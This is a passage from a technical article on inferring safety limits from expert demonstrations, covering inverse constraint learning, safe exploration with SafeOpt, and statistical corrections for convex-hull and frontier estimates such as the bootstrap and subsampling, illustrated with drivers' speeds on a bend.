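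Computing the exact hull also becomes impractical when there are many features. The time needed to find its faces grows roughly as N to the power d/2 for N points and d features, which is 40,000 steps for 200 points and four features but about 10⁴⁶ for forty features. When Chen, As and Krause (2025) applied the idea to the internal activations of language models in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, they therefore learned the faces from examples labelled safe or unsafe instead of computing the exact hull. Accuracy on held-out examples was between 84 and 91 per cent for three models. Learning the faces is practical with many features, but it requires unsafe examples and does not guarantee that everything inside them is safe.

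### Inferring what experts avoided

Developers can use CoCoRL without knowing what the demonstrators wanted. Those who do know can learn more, because an expert who passes up an obvious gain probably has a reason. Most work on *inverse constraint learning* uses this idea. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) defines the task as recovering the constraint that an expert satisfies while maximising a known reward.

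*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) states the underlying argument as a lemma. It applies when an expert's run earns the most reward that any safe run could earn. If replacing a few consecutive actions in that run, then following the best safe continuation, would have earned more, the new actions must break a constraint, since otherwise the expert would not have been optimal.

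Their method learns from the demonstrations how actions change the state, then makes small random changes to the experts' actions and simulates the results, so no real system has to do anything unsafe. It trains a neural network to classify alternatives with higher reward than the experts' actions as violations. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025), a method for controlling robots through language, applies the same rule, treating simulated actions as violations if they give a lower value of the cost function than the demonstration.

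In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the predicted and true unsafe regions, as a fraction of the area covered by either. Their method averaged 0.71, against 0.43 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also had recordings containing possible violations. Agents that planned with the learned maps broke the true constraints in 4 to 9 per cent of time steps, against 14 to 21 per cent with ICSDICE. This is a clear improvement, but it does not make the agents safe. In one maze, an agent violated the constraints 8 per cent of the time with the learned map and never with the true map.

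On the bend, if the developers know that a driver cares only about speed, and the driver never exceeds 66 km/h, the lemma would imply that 70 must be unsafe. If the driver also values comfort, the developers have mistaken the driver's habit for a safety limit, but this error at least makes the agent more cautious. A more serious problem is that the lemma does not apply to dangerous actions that would have gained the experts nothing. The recordings don't show that these actions are violations, and an agent with a different goal may have reason to take them.

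Lindner and colleagues show that weaker knowledge also helps. Suppose each demonstrator was optimal for some reward that is a weighted sum of the features, with weights that may be unknown, and no such reward rates all the demonstrators equally. Policies far enough beyond a corner of the hull are then certainly unsafe, because any reward that made the corner the best choice among the demonstrators would rate these policies higher. In the example with P, Q and R, a plan that spends 18 per cent of the time too close and 20 per cent speeding would be unsafe under these assumptions, while the earlier plan, with 15 and 10 per cent, would remain uncertain. But if the true limits are 20 per cent for each feature, the plan with 18 and 20 per cent is in fact safe. The inference fails because R was not optimal and had kept a margin.

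*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) considers experts who share the same constraints but have different, unknown preferences. The method groups the experts by apparent preference and marks an unvisited state as forbidden if doing so makes the recorded paths sufficiently more probable. In a 6-by-6 grid, with ten runs from an expert who liked grass and ten from one who liked rocks, it correctly marked the water that neither could enter, but it also marked ordinary cells that neither had any reason to visit.

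### Constraints that depend on the vehicle

Learned constraints would be most useful if they applied to other agents. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the example of a speed limit, which is the same for every vehicle. It also tries to transfer constraints learned on a simulated four-legged robot to the same robot with two legs disabled.

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows why this can go wrong. At the blind crest, a car doing 60 km/h needed 46 m to stop. If a wall stands 30 m ahead, the car has not crashed yet, but it inevitably will unless it can steer around the wall. A safe expert never enters such a state and never hits the wall. Safe recordings therefore cannot be used to separate states of failure from states where failure has become inevitable, and inverse constraint learning recovers both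 together. Control engineers call this combined set the *backward reachable tube*.

In simulation, Qadri and colleagues trained the method on about 200 tasks in which a car drove around a circular obstacle. The learned unsafe region resembled the tube they computed directly, and it was larger for a sluggish car than for an agile one. This helps an agent with the same abilities as its experts, because the constraint already includes the room needed to brake. A car that brakes twice as hard needs only 23 m, so constraints learned from weaker cars would restrict it unnecessarily. Qadri and colleagues also show that a sluggish car can still plan well with constraints learned from an agile one, if it plans whole runs. Using those constraints as a last-moment check would be dangerous, because the check could react after the car can no longer recover.

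### Growing a safe set by cautious trial

Trials can reveal the margin that recordings don't show, if something measurable changes before harm occurs. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presents an algorithm for this called SafeOpt. It starts from at least one decision known to be safe, meaning that its result f is at least h. It also assumes that f is *Lipschitz continuous*, which means that f changes by at most L for each unit of distance between decisions, so similar decisions have similar results.

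After some trials, SafeOpt calculates a lower confidence bound ℓ(x) for the result of each decision x. It then accepts a new decision x′ as safe if, for some x already in the safe set,

ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

where d is the distance between the two decisions. Suppose f is the distance in centimetres between the car's tyres and the edge of the lane, and the developers require at least 20. At the experts' 66 km/h the lower bound is 60 cm, and each extra km/h can reduce the distance by at most 5 cm. The vehicle may then try speeds up to 74 km/h. If the lower bound at 74 turns out to be 50 cm, the limit moves to 80. The steps become shorter as the distance approaches 20 cm.

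In each trial, SafeOpt considers decisions that might be the best and decisions that might enlarge the safe set, and tries the one with the most uncertain result. Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability the user chooses in advance, every trial is safe and the algorithm finds a nearly optimal decision among those it can safely reach. They tested it on film recommendations and on electrical stimulation of the spinal cord for injured patients, where a bad choice can cause pain.

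The guarantee depends on L, which *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) lists among the quantities the method assumes are known. If each extra km/h can actually move the car 10 cm towards the edge of its lane instead of 5, the first step to 74 km/h could put it 20 cm outside. SafeOpt also needs a result that deteriorates gradually. If the only measurement is whether the car crashed, the result may jump from good to disastrous between two neighbouring speeds, and no useful value of L exists. The original algorithm also treats each decision as a separate trial, unaffected by earlier ones.

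Later work has tried to reduce the number of trials. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) points out that SafeOpt enlarges the safe set in all directions, even those already known to be inferior. Its own method expands the set only in directions that might contain the best decision. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) extends the approach to whole policies and adds bonuses to the reward, so that the agent explores, expands its safe set and pursues its task at the same time.

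SafeOpt cannot jump over an unsafe region, so Sui and colleagues compare it only with the best decision reachable from its starting points. If every expert passed the crate on the left, the algorithm would never find the equally safe path on the right, because every series of small changes from the left path to the right one goes through the crate. A single demonstration on the right would give it a second starting point.

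## Why the observed hull falls short of the true limit

SafeOpt finds room beyond the recordings by trying new decisions, but developers can estimate part of that room without trying any. This part is the shortfall b − m between the fastest recorded speed and the edge of the behaviour set.

### The fastest of twenty drivers

Suppose 20 experts take a new bend and the fastest does 57 km/h. Assume for now that an expert is equally likely to drive at any speed between zero and b. The chance that one driver stays below a speed v is then v/b, and the chance that all n drivers do is (v/b)ⁿ. The expected speed of the fastest driver, M, follows from this:

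E[M] = ∫₀ᵇ [1 − (v/b)ⁿ] dv = b · n/(n + 1)

With 20 drivers, the fastest reaches 20/21 of b on average, because the 20 speeds divide the range from zero to b into 21 gaps of equal average length. The top gap is the shortfall. Multiplying the highest observed speed by 21/20 corrects for it, so the estimate of b is 57 × 21/20 = 59.85 km/h.

This estimate is *unbiased*, meaning it is right on average over many samples of 20 drivers. In a single sample, it is more often too high than too low. It exceeds b whenever the fastest driver exceeds 20/21 of b, which has a probability of 1 − (20/21)²⁰, or about 62 per cent. The excess is never more than 5 per cent of b, while the rarer underestimates can be larger. Whether an agent should use the corrected limit depends on how harmful overshooting would be.

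Statisticians call this the German tank problem, after wartime estimates of how many tanks Germany had built from the serial numbers of captured ones. Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes (2026), in *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion*, use a factor of n/(n − 1), which gives 60 km/h. They also mention a factor of 2^(1/n), suggested by the statistician R. C. Geary, which gives 59.0 km/h. On the same assumptions, this second estimate is as likely to be too high as too low.

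The assumed spread of speeds matters more than the choice among these factors. Experts do not take bends at 5 km/h. If their speeds are spread evenly between 40 km/h and b, the 21 gaps share a much shorter range, and the unbiased estimate is 57 + 17/20 = 57.85 km/h. The correction falls from 2.85 to 0.85 km/h with the same record and number of drivers.

### An error in one direction

No driver in the sample can be faster than the true limit b, so any error in the observed maximum makes it too low. A hull whose assumptions hold cannot extend past the true limit either, which is why firms measured against it look more efficient than they are. If b is 60 km/h and the fastest driver did 57, that driver appears to be at the limit but is 5 per cent below it. An agent that drives at 59 km/h is still within the range of what experts do, although it appears to have gone 3.5 per cent beyond them.

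More complete records do not solve the problem. Simar and Wilson concluded in 1999 that a researcher should treat even a whole industry as a sample from an infinite population, and every efficiency score as an estimate, because a new firm could outperform every existing one. At the time, most studies reported scores without any measure of uncertainty. Similarly, recordings of every expert who has ever driven the bend would still be a sample, because a future driver may be faster.

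The error is most visible in small samples. Some observations always lie on the hull and get a score of exactly 1. Simar and Wilson call such scores spurious because, in the usual statistical models, a firm has zero probability of being exactly on the true frontier. In *Sampling size and efficiency bias in data envelopment analysis*, Alirezaee, Howland and van de Panne (1998) drew samples of different sizes from a large set of bank branches to measure the effect. They explain that when there are few branches, a large share of them count as efficient and the average score is high, so DEA overstates efficiency more.

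### How fast the shortfall shrinks

Let D be the number of inputs plus the number of outputs. The error of an FDH score shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/D) as the number of observations n grows. If the true set is convex, the error of a DEA score shrinks faster, in proportion to n^(−2/(D+1)).

These rates can be derived from the blind crest example, where D is 2. Suppose the FDH limit for 30 m of clear road is too low by h km/h. Then no recorded driver with 30 m or less drove within h of the true limit for 30 m. Because the true limit rises with clear road, the region where such a driver could have been is roughly a triangle with height h and width proportional to h, so its area is proportional to h². The region is likely to be empty only if it would contain about one driver or fewer on average. That average is proportional to n × h², so the typical h shrinks like n^(−1/2). With D variables,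 the region's volume is proportional to h^D, and h shrinks like n^(−1/D).

DEA can draw a straight line between drivers on either side of a gap, so its limit is too low by h only if a slice of depth h under the curved frontier contains no drivers. The slice's width is proportional to √h in each of the other D − 1 directions, so its volume is proportional to h^((D+1)/2). For small h, the slice is much larger than the FDH region, so it is less likely to be empty.

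Estimators that fit a formula with a fixed number of unknowns usually have errors that shrink like n^(−1/2), where n is the number of observations. In 2018 Wilson used this rate to measure the *effective sample size*, the number of observations that would give such an estimator an error of the same order. If an error shrinks like n^(−κ), the effective sample size is about n^(2κ). In an example from Simar and Wilson, FDH with 1,000 observations and five variables has an effective sample size of about 16. The other figures in the table follow from the same formula.

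| Inputs plus outputs | Effective size of 1,000 observations, FDH | Effective size of 1,000 observations, DEA | Data needed to halve the error, FDH | Data needed to halve the error, DEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 4 times | 2.8 times |
| 3 | 100 | 1,000 | 8 times | 4 times |
| 5 | 16 | 100 | 32 times | 8 times |
| 10 | 4 | 12 | 1,024 times | 45 times |

These figures are only a rough guide because they leave out constants that depend on the shape of the set, but they show that extra variables require many more observations. Simar and Wilson say that with 12 or more variables, which some published studies have, even hundreds of observations do not give meaningful results. Demonstrations can easily have more than 12 variables. Recording speed and position across the lane every second during a ten-second drive through a bend gives about 20.

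One remedy is to combine variables that move together. If drivers who enter a bend fast also leave it fast, a single speed may describe the drive well enough. Another remedy is to assume a formula for the frontier, such as a limit proportional to the square root of clear road. Simar and Wilson warn that a wrong formula gives estimates that converge quickly to the wrong answer.

Averaging over many firms does not remove the bias, because the errors all point in the same direction and do not cancel. With 1,000 firms, five variables and FDH, the random error in an average score is of the order of 1,000^(−1/2), or 0.03, while the bias is of the order of 1,000^(−1/5), or 0.25. As more firms are added, an ordinary confidence interval narrows faster than the bias shrinks, so it eventually excludes the true value.

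### Experts who rarely approach the edge

The rates above assume that experts are reasonably common up to the edge of the behaviour set. Daouia, Florens and Simar (2010), in *Frontier estimation and extreme value theory*, allow for other cases with one output and p inputs. They assume that the density of observations at a small distance h from the frontier is proportional to h^β. If β is zero, the density stays positive up to the frontier and then jumps to zero. If β is positive, observations thin out near the frontier, and if it is negative, they pile up there. The FDH error shrinks like n^(−1/(β+p+1)), so a larger β slows convergence, as extra inputs do.

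The bend has no inputs, so p is 0. If b is 60 km/h and speeds are evenly spread, β is 0 and the expected shortfall for 20 drivers is 60/21, or 2.9 km/h. If the density instead falls in a straight line to zero at b, β is 1. The chance that a driver comes within 5 per cent of b drops from 1 in 20 to 1 in 400, and the expected shortfall rises to 11.7 km/h. With 80 drivers, the expected shortfall is 0.7 km/h when β is 0 and 5.9 km/h when β is 1. Quadrupling the number of drivers therefore cuts the shortfall to about a quarter in the first case, but only to about half in the second.

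Careful experts probably become rarer near the true limit, in which case the factor of 21/20 is much too small. In the example with β equal to 1, the expected speed of the fastest of 20 drivers is 48.3 km/h, and the correction raises this only to 50.7. For drivers who keep to a posted limit of 70 km/h, the same factor is too large, because it raises a correct estimate of 70 to 73.5.

Developers could try to estimate β from the fastest drivers. Daouia and his co-authors adapt a method that compares two gaps. If Y₍ₖ₎ is the speed of the k-th fastest driver among those with no more input than the driver in question, then

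β + p + 1 ≈ log 2 / log[ (Y₍₂ₖ₎ − Y₍₄ₖ₎) / (Y₍ₖ₎ − Y₍₂ₖ₎) ]

The upper gap, from the k-th to the 2k-th fastest driver, covers k places, and the lower gap covers 2k. If speeds are evenly spread, the lower gap is about twice as wide and β comes out as 0. If it is only about 1.4 times as wide, speeds thin out towards the top and β is about 1.

The method needs a lot of data. If the true β is 1, Daouia and colleagues' precision formula gives a standard error of about 0.7 when k is 100. That estimate uses the 400 fastest drivers, who should be only a small part of the sample. Choosing k is also difficult, because the conditions that determine a good choice are hard to check. With a few hundred demonstrations, developers will struggle to tell an even spread from a thinning one.

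### Counting the demonstrations on the edge

*Statistical Approaches for Nonparametric Frontier Models* (Simar and Wilson, 2013) describes frontier estimation as estimating the *support* of a random variable (the region in which it can occur) under assumptions about that region's shape. Mathematicians have studied this problem for random points in convex shapes, and one of their results does not require knowing how the points are distributed.

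Suppose n + 1 experts are drawn independently from the same population, and each demonstration is a point in a space of d features. The last point lies outside the convex hull of the other n exactly when it is a vertex, or corner, of the hull of all n + 1. The order of the draws makes no difference, so every point has the same chance of being a vertex. That chance is the expected number of vertices, E[V], divided by the number of points:

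P(next point falls outside the hull of n points) = E[V₍ₙ₊₁₎] / (n + 1)

Bradley Efron proved this identity in 1965. *The Duality of the Volumes and the Numbers of Vertices* (Buchta, 2021) gives the argument for points drawn uniformly from a convex shape. For such points, the chance on the left is also the expected share of the shape's volume that the hull misses. For other distributions, it is still the chance that the next expert does something outside the hull.

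The chance that the next expert falls outside the observed hull does not show how far outside they will be. With speed alone, the chance that the next driver beats the previous 20 is always 1/21, or 4.8 per cent. The expected gap between the fastest observed speed and the true limit, b, is also 4.8 per cent of b if speeds are spread evenly from zero to b, but it is 19 per cent if their density falls in a straight line to zero at b.

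Efron's identity uses the expected number of vertices, but developers have only one sample. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the share of vertices in that sample is still a usable estimate, with a mean squared error of at most (6d + 7)/n. If 12 of 100 demonstrations with two features are vertices, the estimated chance is 12 per cent. But the guarantee is weak. It allows a typical error of 44 percentage points in this example, and developers would need 7,600 demonstrations to reduce that to five. In simulations, errors were far below the bound.

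For the free disposal hull, developers count the demonstrations that no other demonstration matches or beats on every variable. Chatterjee and his co-authors prove a bound of 3/n for this hull with any number of variables, so 1,200 demonstrations are enough for a typical error of five points.

In the study by Chen and colleagues, 314 of the 322 American banks were efficient under FDH and 90 were efficient under DEA. Another bank from the same population would therefore fall outside the FDH hull about 98 per cent of the time and outside the DEA hull about 28 per cent. Most of these new banks would differ from the existing ones rather than be remarkably good. Likewise, an agent outside a hull with many variables may be doing something ordinary for an expert.

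### Enlarging the hull

Counting vertices also leads to a correction for the size of the hull. Baldin and Reiß (2016), in *Unbiased estimation of the volume of a convex body*, consider N points spread evenly over an unknown convex set, of which N₀ lie in the interior of their hull and the rest on its boundary. Their estimate of the set's volume is

volume of the set ≈ (N + 1)/(N₀ + 1) × volume of the hull

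The interior points show roughly how much volume there is per point. The formula adds that much volume for each boundary point to make up for what the hull misses. Baldin and Reiß assume that the number of points follows a Poisson distribution. They prove that the estimate is never too high on average, and that its average error shrinks exponentially as the expected number of points grows.

With 100 demonstrations and 12 vertices, the factor is 101/89, or 1.135, so the estimated area is about 13 per cent larger than the hull's. If the behaviour set is a rectangle, developers should expect about 12 vertices. A formula in the survey *Methods for Estimation of Convex Sets* (Brunel, 2017) implies that the hull of n points misses about (8/3) ln(n)/n of a rectangle's area, which is 12 per cent for 100 points.

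A larger area does not determine which new behaviours an agent should allow, so Baldin and Reiß also propose a *dilated hull*, which keeps the shape of the hull and stretches it from its centre of gravity. In d dimensions, lengths are multiplied by the volume factor to the power 1/d. Here that is √1.135 ≈ 1.065, an increase of about 6.5 per cent. If the centre of the hull is at 50 km/h and its fastest corner is at 66, the corner moves to 67.

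Even when the points are evenly spread, the correction can go too far. In an example by Chatterjee et al., 100 random points in a rectangle of area 8 have a hull with 15 vertices and an area of 7.27, which is 9 per cent too small. Their estimator, which divides the hull's area by the share of points that are not vertices, gives 8.55, and Baldin and Reiß's formula gives 8.53. Both are about 7 per cent too large.

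There is less evidence about the dilated hull than about the volume estimate. In 500 simulated samples from a polygon, the dilated hull was closer to the true set than the ordinary hull, especially with few points. But Baldin and Reiß measured closeness by adding the area wrongly left out to the area wrongly included, so overshoot and shortfall counted equally. They did not analyse the method further, and Brunel lists its accuracy as an open question. Stretching also moves every edge by the same proportion, so the dilated hull must go beyond the behaviour set wherever the ordinary hull already reaches its boundary.

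Both corrections also assume that experts are spread evenly across the set. If experts become sparser towards the edge, few points show how far the set extends, so the correction is likely to be too small, as it was for the drivers with β equal to 1. Resampling methods can avoid this assumption.

With many features, the volume estimate becomes unreliable. In a ten-dimensional ball, half of the volume lies in the outermost 7 per cent of the radius, so most points are near the surface and very few lie inside the hull of the others. Suppose that 97 of 100 demonstrations with ten features are vertices. The estimated volume of the set is then 101/4, or about 25, times that of the hull. The factor would be 34 with one more vertex and 101 if all 100 demonstrations were vertices, whatever the true volume. Dilating the hull by these three factors would increase its lengths by 38, 42 and 59 per cent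 respectively.

According to Chatterjee et al., the estimate is reliable when the number of points that are not vertices is much larger than √(nd). In the example with two features, there are 88 such points and √(nd) is 14. With ten features, there are three such points and √(nd) is 32. Developers in the ten-feature case would need to describe the demonstrations with fewer features or collect many more demonstrations before they could correct the hull this way.

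## Estimating the shortfall by bootstrap

The corrections so far rely on an assumption about how experts are spread across the behaviour set. The *bootstrap*, which Efron introduced in 1979, lets developers use the demonstrations instead. They treat the estimated frontier as the true one, draw an artificial sample of experts inside it, and build a new hull from that sample alone. The new hull falls short of the old one, and developers can measure the gap because they know both hulls. They repeat this a few thousand times and take the average gap as an estimate of the real shortfall.

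The bootstrap works only if the artificial hulls fall short of the observed hull in the same way as the observed hull falls short of the true frontier. That depends mainly on how the developers draw the artificial samples.

### Why plain resampling fails

The simplest method is to draw n demonstrations at random from the original n, putting each one back before the next draw. Some demonstrations then appear several times and others not at all. This *naive bootstrap* works well for averages but not for a maximum.

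Suppose there are 20 drivers. Each draw misses the fastest one with probability 0.95, so an artificial sample of 20 draws misses that driver with probability 0.95²⁰, or 0.36. In the other 64 per cent of samples, the artificial maximum equals the original one and the gap is exactly zero. But if speeds vary continuously, the fastest of 20 real drivers has no chance of being exactly at the true edge. *Bootstrap Estimation for Nonparametric Efficiency Estimates* (Wilson and Simar, 1995) gives the probability of a zero gap for n observations as 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which tends to 0.63 as n grows, so more data do not solve the problem.

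Plain resampling also underestimates the average shortfall. If speeds are evenly spread, the real shortfall is on average as large as the typical gap between neighbouring speeds. With 20 drivers, plain resampling gives an average of only 0.53 of that gap, and the average never rises above 0.58 in larger samples, so developers who used it would correct for little more than half of the shortfall.

### The smooth bootstrap

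Simar and Wilson address this by drawing the artificial experts from a smoothed version of the data, so that these experts hardly ever land exactly on the old hull. The developers would apply this method at the blind crest as follows.

1. They calculate each recorded driver's score θ̂, which is the output distance from the DEA hull (speed divided by the hull's limit). A, B and C score 1, and D scores 38/44, or 0.864.
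2. They reflect the scores about 1 by adding 2 − θ̂ to the list for each driver, so D contributes both 0.864 and 1.136. Without this step, smoothing would spread some probability above 1, where no driver can score, and leave too little just below 1.
3. They draw n values from the doubled list, with replacement, and add a small random number to each. The size of these random numbers depends on a *bandwidth* h. Because the added noise widens the spread, they then shrink the values towards their average by a factor of 1/√(1 + h²/σ²), where σ² is the variance before the noise.
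4. They fold any value above 1 back below it by subtracting it from 2.
5. They give each driver a new speed, equal to the new score times the hull's limit for that driver's clear road.
6. They build a new hull from these artificial drivers and use it to score whichever driver or agent they are interested in.

Suppose h is 0.03 and D draws the value 1. Noise raises it to 1.04, shrinking reduces it to about 1.037, and folding gives 0.963. The artificial D then drives at 0.963 × 44, or about 42.4 km/h. Four drivers are far too few for a useful result, but the arithmetic would be the same with 400 drivers.

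The developers repeat steps 3 to 6 B times, with B usually 1,000 or 2,000, and obtain a score θ̂*_b each time. The estimated bias and the corrected score are

bias = (1/B) Σ θ̂*_b − θ̂

corrected score = θ̂ − bias

For a 95 per cent confidence interval, they sort the differences θ̂*_b − θ̂ and discard the lowest and highest 2.5 per cent. If l and u are the smallest and largest differences left, the interval for the true score θ is

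θ̂ − u ≤ θ ≤ θ̂ − l

The agent that drove at 47 km/h with 30 m of clear road scored 47/44, or 1.07. Suppose its average score against the artificial hulls is 1.12. The estimated bias is then 0.05 and the corrected score is 1.02, which puts the edge of the behaviour set at about 46 km/h. If the middle 95 per cent of the artificial limits run from 40 to 43.5 km/h, the interval for the agent's score is 0.96 to 1.06. The agent may be inside or outside the behaviour set, although it is clearly outside the observed hull. The interval excludes the original estimate of 1.07 because every artificial hull lies inside the observed one, so the correction can only move the edge outwards.

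This version of the method assumes that scores have the same distribution everywhere. At the crest, this means assuming that drivers who stay far below the limit are as common with 10 m of clear road as with 40 m. Simar and Wilson also published a more complicated version without this assumption.

The estimated bias also depends on the bandwidth. Wilson and Simar applied the method to 70 educational organisations, 27 of which scored exactly 1. The average estimated bias was 0.046 with a bandwidth of 0.053, and 0.032 with a bandwidth of 0.016, which they chose by a different rule. They considered the results fairly robust because the confidence intervals overlapped a great deal. But the correction changed by almost a third, which matters more if an agent will use it as a limit.

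### How often the intervals contain the truth

In their 1999 paper, Simar and Wilson tested the smooth bootstrap and two plain ones on artificial firms with a known frontier. One plain method resampled the firms themselves, as pairs of input and output, and the other resampled their scores. Each firm had one input x and could produce at most (x − 2)^(2/3), so returns to scale varied. The typical firm produced about half of what it could. For each sample size, they ran 1,000 trials of 2,000 bootstrap samples each and counted how often a nominal 95 per cent interval contained the true score of one fixed point.

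| Firms in sample | Smooth | Plain, resampling firms | Plain, resampling scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85.2% | 91.7% | 74.0% |
| 25 | 84.3% | 88.9% | 68.9% |
| 100 | 83.0% | 81.0% | 56.5% |
| 400 | 84.5% | 75.4% | 52.9% |
| 1,600 | 84.6% | 73.9% | 51.7% |
| 6,400 | 86.8% | 73.7% | 58.8% |

None of the methods reached 95 per cent. The smooth bootstrap was clearly the best in large samples, but resampling firms did better with 10 or 25 firms, partly because its intervals were wider. With 25 firms, their average width was 0.17, against 0.13 for the smooth bootstrap. Resampling firms was also erratic. With 10 firms, one of its bias estimates was −3.3, although the bias can only be positive and was actually 0.16.

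Even the smooth bootstrap underestimated the bias. With 100 firms, the true bias was 0.0247, while the smooth bootstrap's estimates averaged 0.0178 and those of the plain methods averaged 0.0100 and 0.0052. An agent that used the smooth correction would therefore still err on the cautious side on average, stopping short of the true edge, but it could go too far in individual samples.

The smooth intervals did better under easier conditions. When the frontier was a straight line through the origin and the estimator assumed constant returns, they contained the true value 92 per cent of the time with 10 firms and 96 per cent with 6,400. With variable returns and 200 firms, coverage was 91 per cent when inputs ranged over 2 units and 83 per cent when they ranged over 8. Developers may therefore get more reliable intervals from demonstrations of similar situations than from the same number spread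 over very different ones.

### Smoothing the frontier as well

The smooth bootstrap draws its artificial experts inside a hull with corners and flat faces, but the true frontier is usually a smooth curve. Kneip, Simar and Wilson (2006), in *Asymptotics and Consistent Bootstraps for DEA Estimators in Non-parametric Frontier Models*, showed that this difference matters because the size of the shortfall depends on how sharply the frontier bends. They proved that a bootstrap that smooths the frontier as well as the scores is *consistent*, meaning that its errors vanish as data accumulate.

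The method takes a wide stretch of the estimated frontier around the point of interest and compresses it. Halving the width and dividing the height by four keeps a parabola exactly the same shape but makes every flat face half as long, so the curvature is preserved and the corners matter less. With 800 firms, one input and one output, moderate smoothing of the frontier raised the coverage of 95 per cent intervals from 91.4 to 96.6 per cent. With two inputs and two outputs, coverage rose only from 84.8 to 88.4 per cent.

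### Subsampling

Kneip and his co-authors also proved that plain resampling becomes consistent if each artificial sample is much smaller than the original. Suppose the developers have 1,000 drivers and draw only 126 at a time (1,000 to the power 0.7). The fastest driver then appears in only 12 per cent of the artificial samples instead of 63 per cent, so most of them have a gap to measure.

A hull built from 126 drivers naturally falls further short than one built from 1,000, so the developers have to scale the result down. For DEA with one input and one output, errors shrink in proportion to n^(−2/3). If m is the size of the artificial samples, then

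m^(2/3) (θ̂*/θ̂ − 1) has roughly the same distribution as n^(2/3) (θ̂/θ − 1)

With these numbers, (126/1,000)^(2/3) is about 0.25. If the small hulls fall short of the observed hull by 8 per cent on average, the observed hull falls short of the true frontier by about 2 per cent. For a confidence interval, the developers find the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the left-hand side, q₁ and q₂, and calculate

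θ̂/(1 + q₂ n^(−2/3)) ≤ θ ≤ θ̂/(1 + q₁ n^(−2/3))

With D inputs and outputs in total, the power is 2/(D + 1) instead of 2/3.

Subsampling needs no smoothing and little programming, but the results depend heavily on m. The table shows how often nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true value in Kneip and colleagues' simulations with 800 firms.

| Size of artificial samples | One input, one output | Two inputs, two outputs |
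|---|---|---|
| 28 | 98.9% | 98.5% |
| 77 | 99.1% | 96.4% |
| 210 | 94.6% | 78.9% |
| 410 | 89.1% | 59.2% |
| 800 (plain resampling) | 77.9% | 35.6% |

A subsample size of 210 was nearly perfect in the simpler case and poor in the other. In 2006, Kneip and his co-authors advised against subsampling because they knew of no reliable way to choose m. In 2011, Simar and Wilson published a method for choosing m from the data. In their 2026 survey, they report that the method works well even in moderately sized samples and often selects an m well below half of n.

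Subsampling is also consistent for the free disposal hull, so developers can use it when they cannot defend convexity. In *Statistical Inference for DEA Estimators of Directional Distances*, Simar, Vanhems and Wilson (2011) say it was then the only practical way to test hypotheses about the whole frontier, such as convexity, but they recommend a simplified smooth bootstrap for intervals at individual points.

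### Checking the intervals with a second bootstrap

The *iterated bootstrap* estimates how much too narrow the intervals are, so that developers can adjust for it. Inside the bootstrap, the observed hull stands in for the true frontier, so the developers know the correct answer, θ̂. From each artificial sample they draw further samples, use these to calculate an interval, and check whether that interval contains θ̂. If nominal 95 per cent intervals contain θ̂ only 85 per cent of the time, they raise the nominal level until the share reaches 95 per cent.

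The adjustment can be large. In Simar and Wilson's 1999 simulations with 200 firms and variable returns, even nominal 99 per cent intervals contained the true value only 90 per cent of the time. The calculation is also long, since 1,000 samples at each level require computing a million new hulls.

Kneip, Simar and Wilson (2009), in *A Computationally Efficient, Consistent Bootstrap for Inference with Non-parametric DEA Estimators*, made it practical with a simpler way of drawing the artificial samples. They resample observations far from the frontier in the plain way, because these cause little trouble. For observations near it, they replace the score with a random number between 1 − τ and 1, where τ sets how near is near. With one input and one output, their rule of thumb for τ is

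τ = 4 (1 − median score) n^(−2/9)

With 200 drivers and a median score of 0.9, τ is 0.12, so the method redraws every score above 0.88. It also smooths the frontier once at the start, using a second bootstrap to choose the amount of smoothing. With 1,000 firms and four variables, computing one interval took about 19 hours on a single processor core. Kneip and colleagues estimated that their earlier method would have taken at least 264 days. Today's computers are faster, and the work is easy to divide among many of them.

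In simulations by Kneip and his co-authors, some extreme settings produced intervals with good coverage while replacing nearly all the scores with random numbers. They dismissed this as chance, but developers who search many settings for good coverage could pick such a setting without noticing that it discards most of their data.

### When a correction is worth making

Subtracting an estimated bias can make an estimate worse, because the bias estimate has errors of its own. Simar and Wilson compare the *mean squared error*, which is the squared bias plus the variance. Without a correction, it is bias² + σ², where σ² is the variance of θ̂. They put the variance of the corrected score at 4σ², because the correction turns θ̂ into 2θ̂ minus the average artificial score, and doubling a number quadruples its variance. If the correction removes all the bias, it helps when 4σ² is less than bias²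 + σ², or

σ² < bias²/3

Developers can estimate σ² from the variance of the artificial scores. The standard deviation has to be below about 58 per cent of the bias.

This rule can be too strict. Suppose 20 drivers have speeds evenly spread between zero and a true edge of 60 km/h. The expected shortfall is 2.9 km/h and the variance of the fastest speed is 7.4, well above a third of the squared shortfall, which is 2.7. Under the rule, the developers should therefore not correct the estimate. But if they draw artificial samples evenly between zero and the fastest observed speed, the average artificial shortfall is 1/21 of that speed, so the correction multiplies the fastest observed speed by 22/21. This raises the variance by about 10 per cent, rather than the 300 per cent the rule assumes, and the typical error falls from 3.9 to 2.9 km/h. The rule's factor of four is based on a fixed average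 artificial score, but that average rises and falls with the original estimate.

Collecting more demonstrations may not change the rule's result. Kneip, Simar and Wilson (2015) note in *When Bias Kills the Variance* that, with one input and one output, the variance of a DEA score at a fixed point inside the set shrinks like n^(−4/3). The squared bias shrinks at the same rate, so the ratio between them levels off.

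The rule also treats overestimating the edge by 2 km/h as no worse than underestimating it by 2 km/h, which is reasonable for ranking firms but not for limiting a vehicle's speed.

### What the demonstrations must satisfy

The proofs behind these methods assume independent draws from a single distribution and the positive density at the frontier mentioned earlier. Ordinary demonstrations can violate any of these assumptions.

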